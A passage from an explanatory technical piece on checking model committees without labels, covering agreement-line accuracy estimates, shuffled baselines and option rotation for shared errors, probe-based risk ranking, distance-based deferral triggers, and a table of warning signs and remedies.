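4. Apply the same line to each network's known accuracy on familiar inputs.

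On photographs with artificial fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. For a network with 95 percent accuracy on clear photographs, the line predicts a probit of 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.192, or 88.3 percent accuracy in fog. The line fitted to the networks' actual accuracies gives 87.4 percent.

A refined version of the method had an average error of 1.5 percentage points in fog and 1.3 on satellite images. It was off by 5.5 points on tumour slides from a new hospital and by 5.0 on wildlife photographs from new cameras. In both of the latter cases, the agreement rates did not lie close to a line, so an operator could have seen without any labels that the estimates might be unreliable. Most of the experiments used at least 150 networks, although versions of one network saved during a single training run also gave fairly good estimates.

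The warning depends on the networks disagreeing. Suppose 10 percent of inputs are a new kind of document, and every network gives the same wrong answer on each one. Agreement will stay high and the line will look normal, but accuracy will be about 10 points lower than predicted. The method is useful for noticing that a committee has become worse on average, but it can't show that the committee has no shared errors.

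### Shared belief or shared habit

Two members that both prefer option C will often choose the same wrong answer without sharing a misconception. A shuffled baseline shows how often to expect this. The operator takes the questions that both members got wrong, shuffles one member's answers among those questions, counts the matches and repeats this thousands of times.

Suppose two members are both wrong on the same 20 questions, and each chose C on 12 of them, A on 4 and B on 4. If their answers are shuffled randomly across those questions, they will match on average on 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 44 percent of them, or about 9. If the members' original answers match on 16, something about the questions must be leading them to the same mistakes.

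Ding applied this test to GPT-4.1 and three Claude models. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both missed (71 percent), compared with 38 percent after shuffling. That many matches would occur by chance about once in 200 tries. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 matched on 6 of the 12 questions they both missed (50 percent), compared with 27 percent after shuffling. This evidence is weaker, because that many matches would occur by chance about 7 times in 100.

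Rotating the options separates the two causes more directly. Suppose "50 mg" is a wrong answer that first appears as option C:

| Order of the options | Letter of "50 mg" | Answer from a member that has learned the wrong dose | Answer from a member that prefers C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | C | C | C |
| Moved by one | D | D | C |
| Moved by two | A | A | C |
| Moved by three | B | B | C |

Ali's rule counts an answer only if it is right in all four orders of the options. A model that guesses with a fixed letter preference has at most a 1 in 256 chance of passing. An operator can look for wrong answers in the same way, by counting the questions on which all committee members choose the same wrong answer text in every order. A person should read these questions, because some will turn out to have a faulty answer key.

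Models can also tend to avoid a particular letter. In Ding's test, GPT-4.1 and its smaller version chose D only about 15 or 16 percent of the time, whether or not the options were in their original order. On 56 percent of questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order.

The test setup can also create false patterns. When each answer used its own random seed (the number that determines its random choices), Ali found no groups of questions that one model tended to get right or wrong together. Such groups appeared clearly when all the questions in one pass shared a seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. The operator should therefore give every answer its own seed and vary any worked examples before treating shared errors as shared gaps in knowledge.

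### Ranking kept inputs by risk

A reviewer who can check only a tenth of the kept inputs should start with the riskiest. Gorbett and colleagues trained a linear classifier to rank the claims that two models both accepted. The classifier used the models' activations and labelled examples to estimate which claims were false.

They measured the ranking by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false agreement receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. A random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. Suppose two false agreements have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct agreements have scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six pairs of one false and one correct agreement, and the false agreement has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

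The best classifier had an average AUROC of 0.82 on new claims from the datasets used to train it. On unseen datasets, the average fell to 0.64 to 0.66, depending on the type of probe. For simple factual statements, reviewing the riskiest 10 percent of agreed claims found 78 percent of the false agreements when the training data came from the same dataset, but 38 percent when it came from other datasets. The ranking on a new dataset was sometimes worse than random, with an AUROC as low as 0.11, so a reviewer would have looked mainly at correct answers.

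A classifier that used only the better model's activations did slightly better than one that used both models' activations. A probe trained to recognise true claims did better still, with an AUROC of 0.90. This suggests that an operator with labelled examples should use them to build the most accurate checker they can, rather than one that looks for signs of shared error.

A simpler score requires no labels beyond those that trained the probes. For each claim that both probes accept, it takes the less certain probe's score and ranks the claim as riskier the closer that score is to the cut-off. Its average AUROC was 0.71 with one type of probe and 0.77 with the other, and it beat chance in every case scored. In one comparison, 10.2 percent of all agreed claims were false, compared with 23.2 percent of the riskiest tenth. At those rates, if a committee keeps 1,000 claims, reviewing the riskiest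 100 finds about 23 of the 102 errors, while reviewing a random 100 finds about 10. The ranking can therefore help choose which claims to review, but it misses the other 79 errors and can't replace the random check.

### A second trigger for deferral

Adding a trigger that doesn't use disagreement may let the scheme defer inputs on which all the members are confidently wrong. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which tests networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that measuring disagreement doesn't explicitly compare an input with the training inputs.

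The operator can make that comparison separately, using a model outside the committee to turn each input into an embedding and measuring its distance to the nearest training example. The scheme defers the input if this distance is greater than the distance for 99 percent of familiar inputs that the students did not train on. On 10,000 familiar inputs, this would add at most 100 calls to the teacher. The embedding comes from a separate model because a student that ignores a feature may place a strange input close to ordinary ones.

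The operator can test this trigger on the withheld class. In the invented example, the committee agreed on a wrong answer for 90 foreign invoices. If the distance trigger defers 72 of them, 18 hidden errors remain. The trigger will not catch a teacher's errors on familiar inputs, because those inputs are close to the training data. To check for such errors, the operator can send a person or a second teacher a small random share of all inputs, along with every input where a mistake would be very serious.

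*Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* (Ginsberg, 2023) describes the Detectron, a test for a whole batch of new inputs. It trains new classifiers to match the existing model on the training data but contradict it on the batch. If they can easily do both, the training data does not determine the right answers for those inputs. Ginsberg ran the process 100 times on familiar inputs and set the threshold at the number of contradictions that only 5 percent of the runs exceeded. With 50 images from a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, the test detected the change 83 percent of the time. The new classifiers' training must stop early, because a large network will eventually learn to contradict the model on every input in any batch.

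| Warning sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A person finds errors in kept answers that the teacher approved | The students copied the teacher's mistakes | Add a student of a second teacher, and send splits between the two to a person |
| Members agree on wrong answers for a withheld class | All students apply the same rule outside their training data | Add a distance trigger, and collect examples of the missing class |
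| Members accept both a claim and its opposite | A tendency to say yes | Ask both versions, and defer contradictions |
| Errors among kept inputs rise while the deferral rate stays the same | A new kind of input that all members misread | Defer that kind of input, then retrain and set the threshold again |
| Shared wrong answers follow the option letter | A shared preference for that letter | Give each member a different order of options |
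| Shared wrong answers keep the same content in every order | A shared misconception or a faulty answer key | Check the key, then add a member with different training |
| Extra members barely reduce the errors among kept inputs | Inputs that are hard for every student of this kind | Add a member made by a different method, or defer those inputs by rule |
| New classifiers fit the training data but contradict the committee on recent inputs | The training data does not settle the answers | Defer the batch until someone has labelled a sample |
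| The teacher finds no errors, and no person has checked | Possibly none, or errors that the teacher shares | Have a person check a random sample, and keep doing so after launch |
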